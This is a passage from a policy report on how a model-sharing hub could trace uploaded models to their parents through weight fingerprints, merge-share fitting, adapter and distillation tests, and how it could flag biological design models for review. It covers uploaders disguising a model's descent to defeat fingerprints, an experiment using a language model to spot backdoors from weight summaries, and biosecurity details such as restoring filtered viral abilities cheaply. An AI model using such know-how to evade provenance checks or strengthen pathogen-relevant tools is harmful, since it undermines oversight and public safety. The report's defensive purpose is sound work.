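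The benchmark also revealed a problem with letting compressed copies inherit their parent's review. The tool traced one fine-tune, Nous-Hermes, to the right parent but labelled it a quantised copy, because fine-tuning had barely changed the weights (cosine similarity 0.9998). A hub that trusted the label would skip the quick benchmark that a fine-tune should get. For very close matches, the hub should examine the small differences in the weights, or run the quick benchmark whenever it can't tell a fine-tune from a quantised copy.

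### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models' layer-by-layer curves had an average correlation of 0.927. Zhang (2025) reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and that the post also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's code.

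Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy was still available. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

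Whether 0.927 is a high score depends on the distribution of scores among unrelated models. It looks remarkable next to the 0.3 to 0.7 that Yoon and colleagues found for most pairs. They also found similar patterns in parts of the models outside the attention layers. But they compared only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9 without one being a copy of the other.

The larger comparison by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, weakens the case further. On the same measure, the scores of independently trained pairs overlapped heavily with those of pairs from the same series, and even a cut-off of 0.92 did not separate them well. The correlation is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed in 2025, although the overlap doesn't clear Huawei, since real derivatives also score high. A sensible next step would have been a test designed for models with different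 architectures, such as Zhu and colleagues' activation-matching version.

The copyright notice is evidence about the code, not the weights, because developers often reuse open architecture code and then train the weights from scratch. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards.

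If Qwen2.5-14B had been on a hub's flagged list, a score of 0.927 would have been reason enough to give Pangu the same checks as a declared derivative, and the hub would not have had to decide who was right. If the match was false, the hub would have spent perhaps $500 on a benchmark, and Huawei's reputation would not have suffered.

To keep the two questions apart, the hub should store the background distribution with every score and update it as new models arrive. It should keep matches private at first and ask the uploader for an explanation, especially if the uploader answered "no parent" on a mandatory form, because a single fingerprint match is not enough to show that the answer was a lie. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model, and a hub could copy that wording.

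### Deliberate disguise

Researchers have shown that deliberately disguising a model can defeat fingerprints once thought robust. The best defense is to combine signals that depend on different properties of the model, so that an uploader would have to defeat all of them without breaking the model.

Some evidence suggests that disguising a model's descent damages the model. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury found that lowering their similarity score to the level of unrelated models reduced the network's performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. Tang and colleagues simulated an uploader who knew exactly how the fingerprint worked but not which texts the checker would use. The similarity fell sharply on the uploader's own test texts but stayed above the cut-off on the secret ones, and stronger attempts damaged the model more.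 A hub could therefore publish its methods and keep its test texts secret. Both experiments tested only a few kinds of disguise on small models, so they don't show that a determined expert would fail.

Disagreement between signals can itself be a reason for review. An undisguised fine-tune should have high cosine similarity to its parent and similar singular values, while an independent model should have neither. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an anomaly when the singular values match but the weights don't match position by position. This can happen innocently, for example when a file converter stores the weights in a different order, so the hub should first rule out known conversions. If none explains the mismatch, the hub should send the model to review even though no single signal has established a parent.

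A scan that finds no match shows only that the upload doesn't visibly descend from a model in the index. The upload could still be a distilled model, and a weight scan can't identify a distilled model's teacher. A clean result should therefore not exempt a large new model from the checks its size would otherwise trigger.

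## Merges, compressed copies, adapters and distilled models

A weight scan works best on a complete model with one parent. A merge has several parents, a quantised copy stores rounded weights, an adapter file lacks most of the model, and a distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher. A hub can handle merges, quantised copies and adapters by extending the scan or asking uploaders for a little more information. It has to examine a distilled model's output to trace the teacher, and the tests for this are still weak.

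### How a merge combines its parents

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of every number in two models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) gives the formula:

merged weight = α × weight in A + (1 − α) × weight in B

Here α is A's share, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, a weight of 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B becomes 0.42 in the merged model.

Other popular methods come close to a weighted sum, as Bin Adil and Aamir explain. Slerp follows an arc between the two parents instead of a straight line, but the parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base and lie so close together that the arc and the line almost coincide. Task arithmetic adds a multiple of each fine-tune's changes to the base, which is a weighted sum if the base counts as a parent. TIES and DARE discard some of the changes before adding the rest, which makes the result noisier but leaves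 each parent's share about right on average.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, fingerprints models of the same shape by sampling their weights in the same places. When a merge is a weighted sum of its parents, its fingerprint is the same weighted sum of their fingerprints, so the tool can calculate each parent's share without reading the full weights.

### Recovering the shares

The tool uses least squares, which means it looks for the shares that minimise the total squared difference between the merge's fingerprint and the weighted sum. If y is the merge's fingerprint, x₀ the base's, and x₁ and x₂ those of two fine-tunes, then:

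y ≈ a₀x₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 1

The difficulty is that x₀, x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. Very different shares then fit almost equally well, and a little noise can change the answer completely. The condition that the shares add up to one gets around this. Replacing a₀ with 1 − a₁ − a₂ and moving x₀ to the left gives:

y − x₀ ≈ a₁(x₁ − x₀) + a₂(x₂ − x₀)

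The fit now compares only what each fine-tune changed. Changes from separate training runs are usually almost perpendicular, so they are easy to tell apart.

For example, suppose a base has the weights (10, −20, 30) and two fine-tunes have the weights (11, −20, 30) for A and (10, −19, 30) for B. A merge that is 60% A and 40% B has the weights (10.6, −19.6, 30). A wrong guess that swaps the shares gives (10.4, −19.4, 30), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99998 with the real merge. Subtracting the base leaves (0.6, 0.4, 0) for the real merge and (0.4, 0.6, 0) for the wrong guess. Their similarity is then only 0.92, which makes the correct shares easy to identify.

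The method still works poorly when two candidates differ from the base in nearly the same way, for instance because one is a fine-tune of the other. The tool warns when the correlation between their changes exceeds 0.95.

### Deciding whether a model is a merge

The fit produces shares for any model, even one that isn't a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore also measure how much the mixture improves on the best single parent:

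evidence = 1 − (error left by the mixture ÷ error left by the best single parent)

An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterward scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune that only shares a base with the candidates scores about 0.25, because adding a second parent always reduces the error slightly. The tool labels a model a merge only if it scores 0.30 or above.

Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on three models from the Mistral family whose ancestry was public.

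| Model | Published ancestry | Recovered shares | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Two parents, with shares that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 | 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three parents: 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 0.219 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descends from Monarch-7B alone | 1.000 for Monarch, about 0 for two decoys | About 0 | Single parent |

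NeuralPipe's maker had published a separate curve of shares for the attention part of each layer. The tool's layer-by-layer estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with that curve and were never off by more than 0.048. For the other main part of each layer, the correlation was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents are too alike to estimate their separate shares from the data.

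For Monarch, every share was within 0.011 of the published value, yet the tool did not certify the model as a merge. Monarch's maker used a method that randomly discards 40% of each parent's changes, which leaves a lot of noise. Two of the three parents had also changed the base in nearly the same way (correlation 0.987). Monarch's evidence score was below the 0.25 typical of an ordinary fine-tune, so a threshold low enough to certify Monarch would also certify ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

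As with the tool's other verdicts, a hub could act on weaker evidence by using the estimated shares even when the verdict is ambiguous. But three models from one family are too few to show how often the shares would mislead the hub.

### Finding the candidate parents

The shares depend on which candidates the hub supplies. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed AlphaMonarch's grandparents as candidates but left out Monarch, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The evidence score was too low for the tool to call AlphaMonarch a merge, but a hub that looked only at the shares would have misjudged how the model was made.

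An ordinary scan doesn't provide a good list of possible parents, because it suggests a merge only when an upload matches bases from two different families, and most merges combine fine-tunes of one base. The hub therefore needs fingerprints of fine-tunes as well as bases. At 1.5 MB each, fingerprints of the 151,448 known Qwen derivatives would take up a manageable 227 GB or so. Fitting them all at once would fail because many are nearly the same, so the hub would need a shortlist, which could combine the declared parents with the stored models most similar to the upload.

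The procedure by Qiu and colleagues that returns a set of likely ancestors might also help to draw up the shortlist. But in its test cases with two ancestors, one ancestor descended from the other, so they don't show that it would find both parents of a merge. All the models tested had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

It would be easier for the hub to require the configuration file that merging software uses, which lists the parent models and their shares. The makers of NeuralPipe and Monarch both published theirs. The scan would then only have to confirm that the file is accurate.

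Some merges, such as Goliath-120B, stack layers from several models to make a deeper one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool rejects these merges instead of returning a guess. A hub could send them straight to a quick benchmark, because few people make such models without saying so and the extra layers are visible in the file header.

### What share should trigger a review

If every parent of a merge descends from the same flagged base model, the hub should treat the merge as a derivative of that model, whatever each parent's share. A merge of two GLM-5.3 fine-tunes, for example, is as much a derivative of GLM-5.3 as either parent. The shares matter when the hub has flagged one particular parent, such as a fine-tune that gained a dangerous skill.

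A model that takes 20% of its weights from a parent with a particular skill may have nearly all of that skill or none of it. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) combined models that follow instructions with models adapted to particular languages. Raising the language-adapted model's share tended to make the merge worse at following instructions. Simple averaging worked best for most languages and tasks but worst for Basque. A merge can also lose abilities its parents had, which *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) tries to restore by giving them more weight. The same parents can therefore produce merges with quite different skills.

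A parent model's overall share of a merge can also hide large differences between layers. In NeuralPipe's published recipe, one parent's share of the attention weights runs from 0 at one end of the model to 1 at the other.

Nobody can convert a parent's share of a merge into a level of skill, so a hub could base its cut-off on measurement error instead. The errors in these tests were at most about 5 percentage points, except where the parents were nearly identical, so a measured share of 10% probably reflects a real contribution. Any merge with at least 10% from a flagged parent would get a quick benchmark in the area of concern. If it scored about as well as that parent, the parent's decision would apply to it too. If it scored clearly higher, it would get a fresh review. To stay under the cut-off, an uploader would have to use less of the flagged parent, which would probably weaken the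 skill, though not always.

### Quantised copies

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels. If the levels are 0.04 apart, the weights (0.12, −0.31, 0.07, 0.28) round to (0.12, −0.32, 0.08, 0.28), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is still 0.9997.

A scanner must convert the stored codes back into ordinary numbers before comparing them. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this for GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. It also undoes the conversion software's rearrangement of some weights. For a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, the tool read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file and measured a similarity of 0.998 to the parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. Thakur and Khoury, using their own score on much smaller models, got an average of 0.999 for six copies stored at 8 or 6 bits.

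Outputs are less reliable for identifying quantised copies. *TokenPrint* measures the overlap between two models' most likely next words. The overlap with the original model was 0.92 for an 8-bit copy, but only 0.85 and 0.82 for two 4-bit copies. The highest overlap between two different models was 0.81.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't yet unpack GPTQ and AWQ, two other 4-bit formats. For the one GPTQ copy in its benchmark, the signals it could compute still ranked the right parent first. This limitation and the tool's inability to read pickle files come from the software, not the method, and a hub could fix both by writing converters. Until then, the hub could ask uploaders who use these formats to add a readable version.

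Heavy rounding and light fine-tuning change the weights by similar amounts, so at 4 bits or fewer the tool labels a quantised copy as a fine-tune and adds a note that it may be only a copy. To tell which it is, the hub could compress the parent with the same software and compare the result with the uploaded file. In the simplest schemes, rounding never moves a weight by more than half the distance between levels, or 0.02 in the example. Larger changes across many weights would suggest that somebody had also trained the model. Some quantisation software adjusts its rounding to sample texts, so even copies with no added training won't always match exactly.

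### Adapters

A scanner can't compare an adapter's weights with the base model's, because the file doesn't include the base. The shapes of the adapter's weights usually narrow the possible bases only to a family of models, because every fine-tune of a base has the same shapes.

According to *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026), adapters trained separately on the same base and task tend to change the weights in related directions. A hub could therefore look for clues about a new adapter's base by comparing it with adapters whose base is known, without running any model.

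The same work tested detection of a known adapter inside mixtures of two, four or seven adapters. The method perfectly separated mixtures that contained the adapter from those that simply lacked it. When the comparison mixtures instead replaced it with another adapter for the same base and task, the method detected only about half of the mixtures that contained the known adapter, at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. The method is therefore better at indicating a family than at identifying a particular adapter.

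A hub also needs to know what an adapter does, which is hard to tell from its weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how training had changed another model's weights and asked it to spot backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. In the main tests, it caught 40 of 47 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 80 clean models. With adapters, it caught none of 48. When it saw a comparison of outputs instead, it caught 41 of the 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. A different summary might work better, since one table in the summary covered a part of the model that these adapters left unchanged. Backdoors also differ from dangerous capabilities, but the result is still a good reason to run adapters as well as inspect their files.

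Researchers are also studying whether an adapter's weights reveal the subject of its training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) poses this as a test in which a classifier must identify the subject of a dataset it has never seen. A reliable classifier would let a hub detect an adapter trained on virology even if the model card didn't mention it.

The hub can't run an adapter without its base model, so it should require the uploader to name the exact base and version, then check that the adapter loads on it. Naming the base is easy for honest uploaders, because nobody can use an adapter without knowing which base it fits. If the named base is on the hub's flagged list, the hub can treat the adapter like any other fine-tune. If the base isn't publicly available, the hub could hold the adapter back until the uploader provides access to the base for testing.

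A false base name would often show up at this stage. The adapter might not load, or it might load but make the base worse at the task on the model card. The hub could then try other bases of the right shape. An adapter will often work on several closely related models, but knowing the model family is usually enough for triage.

Testing adapters can take fewer computing resources than testing full fine-tunes, because the hub can keep one copy of a flagged base in memory and attach many adapters to it in turn. If an uploader has merged an adapter into the base and uploaded the complete model, the ordinary weight scan should find the parent. Thakur and Khoury's three test models of this kind had an average score of 0.998. However, users can combine several adapters after downloading them, and a hub can't test every combination.

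### Why a weight scan misses the teacher

Distillation adjusts the student's weights, whatever their starting values, to make the teacher's text more likely. It doesn't use the teacher's weights directly, and many different sets of weights can produce similar text.

Thakur and Khoury confirmed this with small language models whose students started from fresh random weights. Three students had an average similarity of 0.002 to their teachers, while independently trained models averaged 0.003. The students had still learned from their teachers, since they agreed with the teacher's first choice of next word 1.4 percentage points more often than the independently trained models did.

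If the student started from an existing model, as DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did, the scan can still find that base. The hub has to compare outputs to look for the teacher.

### Tests that use a model's outputs

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that language models remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. The test measures how well the upload predicts each example in a sample of a base model's training data, compared with an unrelated reference model, and then checks whether the upload predicts later examples better. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an independent model would show this pattern only by chance, and the test can give an exact p-value.

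The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. In trials on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test also revealed a mistake in the documentation of an official Pythia model, which its developer had apparently trained on a different version of the dataset than the documentation named.

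Running a million short texts through a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 75 minutes on one A100 chip, which would cost $2.50 at $2 per chip-hour. The main obstacle is that the hub needs the base model's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only a part, such as the Wikipedia articles. They tested fine-tunes and averages of fine-tunes, but not models distilled from another model's text. Since a hub already has the weights, the test is most useful as a second check when the weight scan is unclear.

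*TokenPrint* needs no training data. It gives each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and records the 20 most likely next tokens. To compare two models, it divides the number of tokens their lists share by the number that appear in either list, then averages the result over all the prompts. If two lists share 10 tokens, the score for that prompt is 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33.

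This worked fairly well for finding a student's base. For each of five R1 students, the right base was among the two most similar of 33 candidates, but ranked first only once. Processing 32 models took less than four GPU-hours, or at most 7.5 minutes each. At $2 per GPU-hour, testing 10,000 weekly uploads would cost about $2,500.

Finding the teacher was much harder. The researchers compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, and the R1 students did not stand out (p = 0.13). Two Qwen3 models that were not R1 students agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts, slightly more than any student did. With only 13 models, the test could have missed a modest effect.

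*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that models have in common. Many unrelated models give the same answer when it is correct, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a relationship. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method picks 40 to which the source model consistently, and with some confidence, gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model usually doesn't choose. It then tests the suspect model on each question four times, with the options in different orders.

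Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Building the test for a source model took about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds. The method needs the source model's probabilities but only written answers from the suspect model.

At that rate, an unrelated upload compared with 37 flagged bases would have about a 31% chance of a false match if the errors were independent. The hub would do better to use this test to confirm matches from the weight scan.

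Zhang and colleagues included distilled models in their benchmark, but counted each one as related to the base model it started from, not to its teacher. For example, they counted a Qwen model trained on reasoning text from R1 as a relative of Qwen. The high success rate therefore does not measure success at finding teachers.

| What the test compares | What the hub needs | Main result | Computing time | Finds the teacher? |
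|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of training order | The base's training data in order, and the upload's probabilities | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes | About 75 minutes per million short texts | Not tested |
| Likely next tokens | The upload's top 20 tokens for 250 prompts | Right base in the top two for five of five students | Up to 7.5 minutes per model | Not in one small trial |
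| Shared wrong answers | The source's probabilities and the upload's written answers | 87.8% of related pairs at 1% false positives | 4.5 minutes to build, 38 seconds per check | Not tested |

Shared training data can make independently trained models look related in output tests, as it can in comparisons of activations. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tried an earlier output test on two independently trained Pythia models with nearly the same data, the pair scored 0.80, higher than the 0.77 a real fine-tune scored against its base. *TokenPrint* points out more generally that if copied weights and shared data can lead to the same outputs, no score based on outputs alone can tell them apart.

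### Looking for the teacher

A more promising approach is to compare the student with its own base. In the *TokenPrint* trial, the R1 student built on Llama agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the Llama model it came from. The 79% alone was unremarkable, but the 10-point rise suggests that training had made the student more like DeepSeek's models.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) builds a test on this idea, using the student's original base as the reference. It covers real distilled models, including DeepSeek's six official R1 students, and cuts off long outputs so that length alone can't identify the teacher. A hub could use its weight scan to find the base this test needs. The accuracy of any such test is hard to know because many current models may already have learned from each other's text. For their controlled trials, the researchers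 mostly paired models from different American companies, whose terms restrict such training.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) picks the most likely teacher from a list by comparing each candidate's outputs with the student's. It covers image classifiers and image generators, not chatbots. Because it chooses the candidate with the highest score, it would name a teacher even if the real one wasn't on the list. A hub would need to set a minimum score and name no teacher if every candidate fell below it.

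A hub should therefore ask uploaders which models supplied training text, as Chae and colleagues propose in their safety card. If an uploader names a flagged teacher, the hub should run a quick benchmark before deciding whether to do a full review, because a student learns only some of what its teacher can do. A student that trained on R1's solutions to maths problems, for example, may have learned nothing new about biology.

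When the uploader doesn't name a distilled model's teacher, identifying it is rarely worth much effort, because a quick benchmark in the area of concern measures the student's ability regardless of the teacher. The hub can't run a benchmark on every upload, so it needs other easily checked signals to choose which possible students to test.

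## Scientific and biological domain as a trigger

A model's scientific domain, meaning the kind of data it works with, can be a trigger for capability review. This trigger is useful mainly for biology. Specialised biological models can help people assess or design proteins, genes and viruses, but most are far smaller than a leading chatbot, so triggers based on size or training compute usually miss them.

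### Why size rules miss biological models

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, most of which have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned 253 of these from an existing model. The most common base was ESM-2, a family of protein language models, with 58 fine-tunes. A protein language model learns from strings of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text.

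The table's training compute estimates use the same formula as before. The ESM-2 figures are for versions that the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others trained on about 315 billion tokens for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters.

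| Model | Works with | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, smallest version in the study | Proteins | 8 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| ESM-2, largest version in the study | Proteins | 3 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | Text | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The larger protein model took about a hundredth as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter chatbot in the earlier example. A trigger set at 10²⁵ FLOP would miss all three biological models. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* reports that even the lower threshold for biology in the revoked US order appeared to cover only three known models in 2024.

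A hub could set a much lower compute threshold for biological models, but it would first have to identify them. Compute is probably also a weaker guide to risk for these models than for chatbots. Halstead argues this because biological tools differ so much from one another, and Epoch AI adds that progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, such as the structure predictor AlphaFold. But the two kinds do different jobs, so the gap doesn't show which is riskier.

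### Recognising a biological model

An uploader can leave out some signs of a model's domain, but the model needs others in order to work.

| Signal | What points to biology | Can the uploader leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and model card | Words such as "protein" or "genomics" | Yes |
| Named training data | Databases such as UniProt | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Entries for amino acids or DNA letters | Only if users can get the file elsewhere |
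| Architecture in the configuration file | A design used mainly for proteins or DNA | Not without breaking standard software |
| Input and output layers | A tiny vocabulary, or inputs for the positions of atoms | No |

The tokenizer is the clearest signal for models that read sequences. The ESM-2 tokenizer has about 30 entries, most of which stand for single amino acids, while a chatbot's tokenizer usually has tens of thousands or more. If the tokenizer is missing, the hub can check the vocabulary size in the header of the weight files, which contain a table with one row per entry. A small vocabulary doesn't prove that a model is biological, since models that write music or play chess can have one too.

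The hub can settle doubtful cases with a short test that hides one amino acid at a time in some well-known proteins and measures how well the model guesses it. Guessing at random among the 20 standard amino acids gives an average error of ln 20, or about 3.0. On proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, Maiwald and colleagues' best model had an error of 1.05, equivalent to choosing among about three amino acids (e^1.05 ≈ 2.9). If the tokenizer is missing, the hub can try the common public ones. If none works, it can hold the model back until the uploader supplies the right one, since downloaders would need it too.

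DNA models are sometimes harder to spot. Some have a vocabulary of single DNA letters or short strings of them, but others use a general tokenizer that could represent any text. The hub could test models with a general tokenizer on DNA and on English. Models that design protein structures may have no tokenizer, because they work with the positions of atoms. The hub would have to look at their input layers and any code that comes with them.

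Naming the training data is optional, but it can reveal more about a model than its domain does. Of the 1,009 models for which Epoch AI had this information, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, and 93 used UniProt. Another 38 used GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences, so a model trained on it probably involves pathogens.

A model's descent also helps identify its domain. If the hub adds ESM-2 and other popular biological base models to its fingerprint index, it could recognise many fine-tunes with blank model cards. It would first have to check that the fingerprints work on these models, because researchers have tested them mostly on chatbots.

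Checking a model's name against a public registry is less reliable. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon project, found three later versions of the protein designer RFdiffusion in a specialised Epoch AI database, but only the original in Epoch AI's general database. ProteinMPNN, another influential protein design tool, was missing from the data the project used.

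### The Global Risk Index

The best evidence on how many biological models deserve close attention comes from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025 by RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The published index covers 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Slides by Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, give a total of 1,131, with 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search.

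The team sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and pathogen property prediction. It shortlisted 367 tools with potentially leading capabilities, then picked 57 of them for detailed assessment, balancing tasks, tool types and capabilities relevant to misuse.

Assessors considered what each of the 57 tools could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined these judgements into one score. Based on the scores, they rated 13 tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action.

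A hub would have to adapt this scoring, because a model becomes easy to get as soon as the hub publishes it. The capability and maturity scores would therefore matter more than availability. The hub also cannot assume that developers keep the most worrying tools private. Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, and that 61.5% of the high-concern tools (8 of 13) were fully open source.

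The Index also gives a rough precision for a trigger that flags every biology model. Suppose a Red rating means a tool needs a capability review. If none of the tools outside the final 57 would have been rated Red, precision is 13 out of 1,107, or 1.2%. If the whole shortlist of 367 had the same share of Red tools as the 57, about 84 would be Red, and precision would be 7.6%. The second figure is probably too high, because the 57 were state-of-the-art tools, but even 7.6% would mean about 12 unnecessary reviews for every useful one.

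The hub can't copy the list of Red tools because the Index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people who might misuse them. A fixed list would also go out of date quickly, since almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

RAND is now building a continuously updated successor. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes plans to find new tools through automated web searches and use a specialised language model to read their technical descriptions. The model would do a preliminary risk screening and help decide which tools experts should assess first. This is close to a triage rule for biology, but it would rely mainly on developers' descriptions of their tools, not on the weights. RAND plans to publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments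 for trusted government users, so a hub would need a separate agreement to see the detailed assessments.

The Observatory will also offer a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters. A hub could ask uploaders of biology models for the result and, as with declared training compute, treat it as a possible reason for review but not for exemption. RAND says the calculator won't function as a safety certificate.

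### What the model can design or predict

Hubs would remove many of the false alarms by also asking what a biological model can design or predict, because the domain alone doesn't show what the model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI companies, makes a similar distinction. It concentrates on tools for design, engineering and optimisation, and largely sets aside those for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control.

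Chan and colleagues list the achievements that separate a simple predictor from a dangerous designer. A model may predict a protein's structure or function, improve an existing sequence, design a working protein, write a gene or write a whole genome. Making a viable organism is a further achievement, and making a hazardous one is another. Researchers have used the Evo models to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory. As of Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in tests.

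Models that predict are sometimes riskier than models that design. Several tools that the Index rated Red perform tasks such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Such a predictor may deserve review more than a model that designs new enzymes for detergent. The hub should therefore ask about a model's subject as well as its task.

| What the model does | Suggested treatment |
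|---|---|
| Classifies images or samples, or checks data quality | Publish, and check a random sample later |
| Predicts protein structure or general function | Quick benchmark for new base models; fine-tunes follow the usual rules for derivatives |
| Designs proteins or small molecules | Quick benchmark, and review if the model beats what people can already download |
| Predicts traits of human pathogens or toxins, such as immune evasion | Review |
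| Writes whole genomes, or designs viruses or ways to deliver genes into cells | Review |

The hub could place a model in the table by asking the uploader and having a language model check the answer against the model card and any linked paper. Epoch AI used a similar method to find models for its database. GPT-5-mini read the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 papers and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each. Epoch AI then checked the full text of the maybes, because missing a relevant paper was worse than reading an irrelevant one. The hub could likewise give uncertain models a second check, since missing a model that needs review is worse than checking one that doesn't.

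The declared task can understate what a model is able to do, however. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models only to fill in hidden amino acids, yet they could use them to predict the effects of mutations with no further training. The calculation compares two probabilities that the model gives for the same position:

mutation score = ln(probability of the new amino acid) − ln(probability of the original)

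If a protein model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.40 and the new one 0.02, the mutation's score is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.40), or about −3.0. A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation would damage the protein. The calculation also works for viral proteins, so a hub shouldn't treat a general protein model as harmless just because its card never mentions viruses.

A quick benchmark can measure this ability with existing data. ProteinGym, for example, includes results from 217 sets of laboratory experiments on mutations, 31 of them on viral proteins. It compares a model's ranking of mutations with the measured ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing. Most of these models are small, so running them takes little computing power.

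A full review of a design tool needs more care than a review of a chatbot. Halstead points out that testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice mostly reproduces what experts already know, whereas testing a design tool could create new dangerous information. Confirming that a design works might require making it. Halstead recommends starting with the published literature on what each tool can do. A hub could follow that advice and limit its own tests to existing laboratory data.

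### Models trained without dangerous data

Some developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. An uploader might reasonably ask a hub to exempt such a model from review.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how much protection filtering the training data gives. They trained 23 models in five sizes, some on a full set of about 49.5 million protein sequences and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the data, the proteins from families of viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed 4.8%, covering all viral proteins and their close relatives.

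Filtering did weaken the larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on ProteinGym's 31 viral experiments by 0.124 and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a hub couldn't assume that a filter had removed the particular ability it was worried about. In models with 150 million parameters or fewer, filtering had no statistically significant effect on predictions about mutations.

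Further training on the removed sequences restored average performance to the level of the unfiltered model. The most expensive case used at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.4% of the original training compute, and cost between $47 and $79. That price doesn't include finding suitable data, but Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the relevant sequences are public.

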